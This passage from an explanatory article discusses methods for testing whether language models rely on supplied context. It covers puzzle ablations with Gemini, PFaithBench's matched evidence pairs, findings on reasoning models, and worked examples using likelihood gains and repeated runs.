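Majmudar and Filatova also had Gemini judge whether each altered puzzle still supported the original answers. On 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini scored at least as high on a version it had judged unsolvable as on the original. They count this as evidence that the model didn't derive its answers from the examples, but the count overstates the evidence. Fourteen are ties, including a puzzle on which Gemini scored zero both times. In the other seven, Gemini scored higher on the altered version, but each version was run only once, so chance could explain the difference.

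The Estonian, Welsh and Swedish puzzles give clearer evidence, because Gemini answered every question on them correctly after the targeted removal. Models are trained on plenty of text in these languages, so knowledge of the language is a likely explanation even if the puzzles were not in the training data.

The score can also overstate how much removing an example hurts performance. In a puzzle about Pali, an ancient Indian language, only one example contains *hoti* ("is"), and two questions require that word. But one of them asks for a translation of *rājo gāmassa devo hoti*, and the puzzle supplies the words for "king", "village" and "god". A solver can guess that the remaining word means "is" and use it in the other question. Gemini scored 0.88 on this puzzle both with and without the example.

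Despite these flaws, the Question Damage Score estimates which example a solver ought to need, which a likelihood score can't do. A leave-one-out drop in likelihood shows only which example affected the model's predictions. A model that answers correctly without a needed example has relied on something else, such as memory or clever inference.

### Pairs with and without the evidence

PFaithBench extends this idea to ordinary questions. It pairs each question with a passage that contains the answer and a nearly identical one that doesn't. The model should answer when given the first passage and say "I don't know" when given the second. A likelihood score can't test this, because it measures how probable a given answer is, not whether the model should have answered.

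For 35 of the 39 models, answering without enough evidence was clearly more common than declining when the evidence was there. Zhang and colleagues call a correct unsupported answer "leakage", since the model probably remembered it. All the models showed some leakage, and in most model families it increased with size.

Using the same question in both conditions means that differences between questions can't explain the result. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained to answer questions from one source, where all the training passages were adequate, and decline questions from another, it learned to tell the sources apart. It then answered 63% of questions from the first source whose passage lacked the evidence, and declined 62% of questions from the second whose passage contained the answer. Training on matched pairs from both sources reduced these figures to 18% and 8%. In a test with unmatched questions,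 the first model's response to the source could have been mistaken for sensitivity to evidence.

### Do reasoning models use context less?

In *Lost-in-the-Later*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues measured how much of a model's open-ended answers came from a supplied text, in English, Spanish and Danish. The share was about 50% to 76%, and it fell, though not drastically, when the text contradicted real-world facts. Reasoning models used the text less than other models. Ordinary models told to reason step by step also used it less, gave shorter answers and recalled less of the text.

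When the text agrees with what a model already knows, a matching statement could come from the text or from that knowledge. Results with text that contradicts the model's knowledge are therefore better evidence that the model relies on the text.

PFaithBench found more mixed results when it tested twelve Qwen models with and without reasoning. Reasoning made ten of them more likely to answer without enough evidence. For Qwen3.6 27B, the rate rose from 28% to 57%, but for Qwen3.5 9B it fell from 32% to 17%. On passages with edited facts, reasoning raised accuracy in nine of the twelve, partly because most of these models declined to answer less often.

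Reasoning seems to make many models more willing to answer, whether or not the passage contains the evidence. Being more willing to answer isn't the same as ignoring the passage. Anyone relying on a particular model needs to test it in the mode they will use.

### Two scores taken through the tests

Suppose a summary of a council's minutes says "The council approved the Kestrel Road tram line on Tuesday." The minutes raise the sentence's log-likelihood by 14.0 nats, a high score, even though they record that the council postponed the vote.

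The first check is to look at the gain for each token. "Kestrel Road" gains 8.0 nats, "tram line" 3.5 and "Tuesday" 2.5. "Approved" loses 0.5, and the other words gain 0.5 between them. The whole score therefore comes from the details rather than the claim.

The next step is to change the passage and the claim.

| Passage | Gain of "approved" sentence | Gain of "postponed" sentence | Difference |
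|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda for the same meeting, with no decision | 14.6 | 14.5 | 0.1 |
| Real minutes | 14.0 | 17.2 | −3.2 |
| Minutes edited to record approval | 17.5 | 14.1 | 3.4 |

The agenda produces an even higher score than the minutes, so the 14.0 nats come from the topic and the names. The real minutes favour "postponed" by 3.2 nats and the edited ones favour "approved" by 3.4, so the scoring model does respond to the recorded decision. Reading the minutes confirms that the summary's sentence depends on them for its details but contradicts them on the vote.

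The score can be low even when a model has used its context. For example, an assistant that reasons before it answers is given a staff handbook and asked how many days of leave new employees get. It answers "25", as the handbook says. Removing the handbook but keeping the reasoning lowers the answer's probability from 0.98 to 0.97, so the score is 0.01 nats.

The highest possible score here is 0.03 nats, which is too small to support a conclusion. The measurer therefore reruns the assistant 100 times per condition, letting it write new reasoning each time.

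| Condition | Answers "25" | Answers "27" | Says it can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original handbook | 96 | 0 | 0 |
| No handbook | 31 | 1 | 35 |
| Handbook edited to say 27 | 3 | 94 | 0 |
| Sentence reworded, still 25 | 95 | 0 | 1 |
| Sentence about leave removed | 28 | 1 | 55 |

In the remaining runs, the model answered with other numbers. The score from the first two rows is ln(0.96/0.31), or 1.13 nats, so the low score came from holding the reasoning fixed. The edited handbook is stronger evidence, because the model's answer matched it in 94 runs, while rewording the sentence made almost no difference. If most answers had stayed at 25 after the edit, memory or a common guess would have been the better explanation.

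In the last row, where the sentence about leave was removed, the assistant still answered "25" in 28 runs, presumably because 25 days is a common allowance. This is a separate problem, because the assistant doesn't reliably detect that the information is missing, even though it relies on the handbook when the sentence is present.
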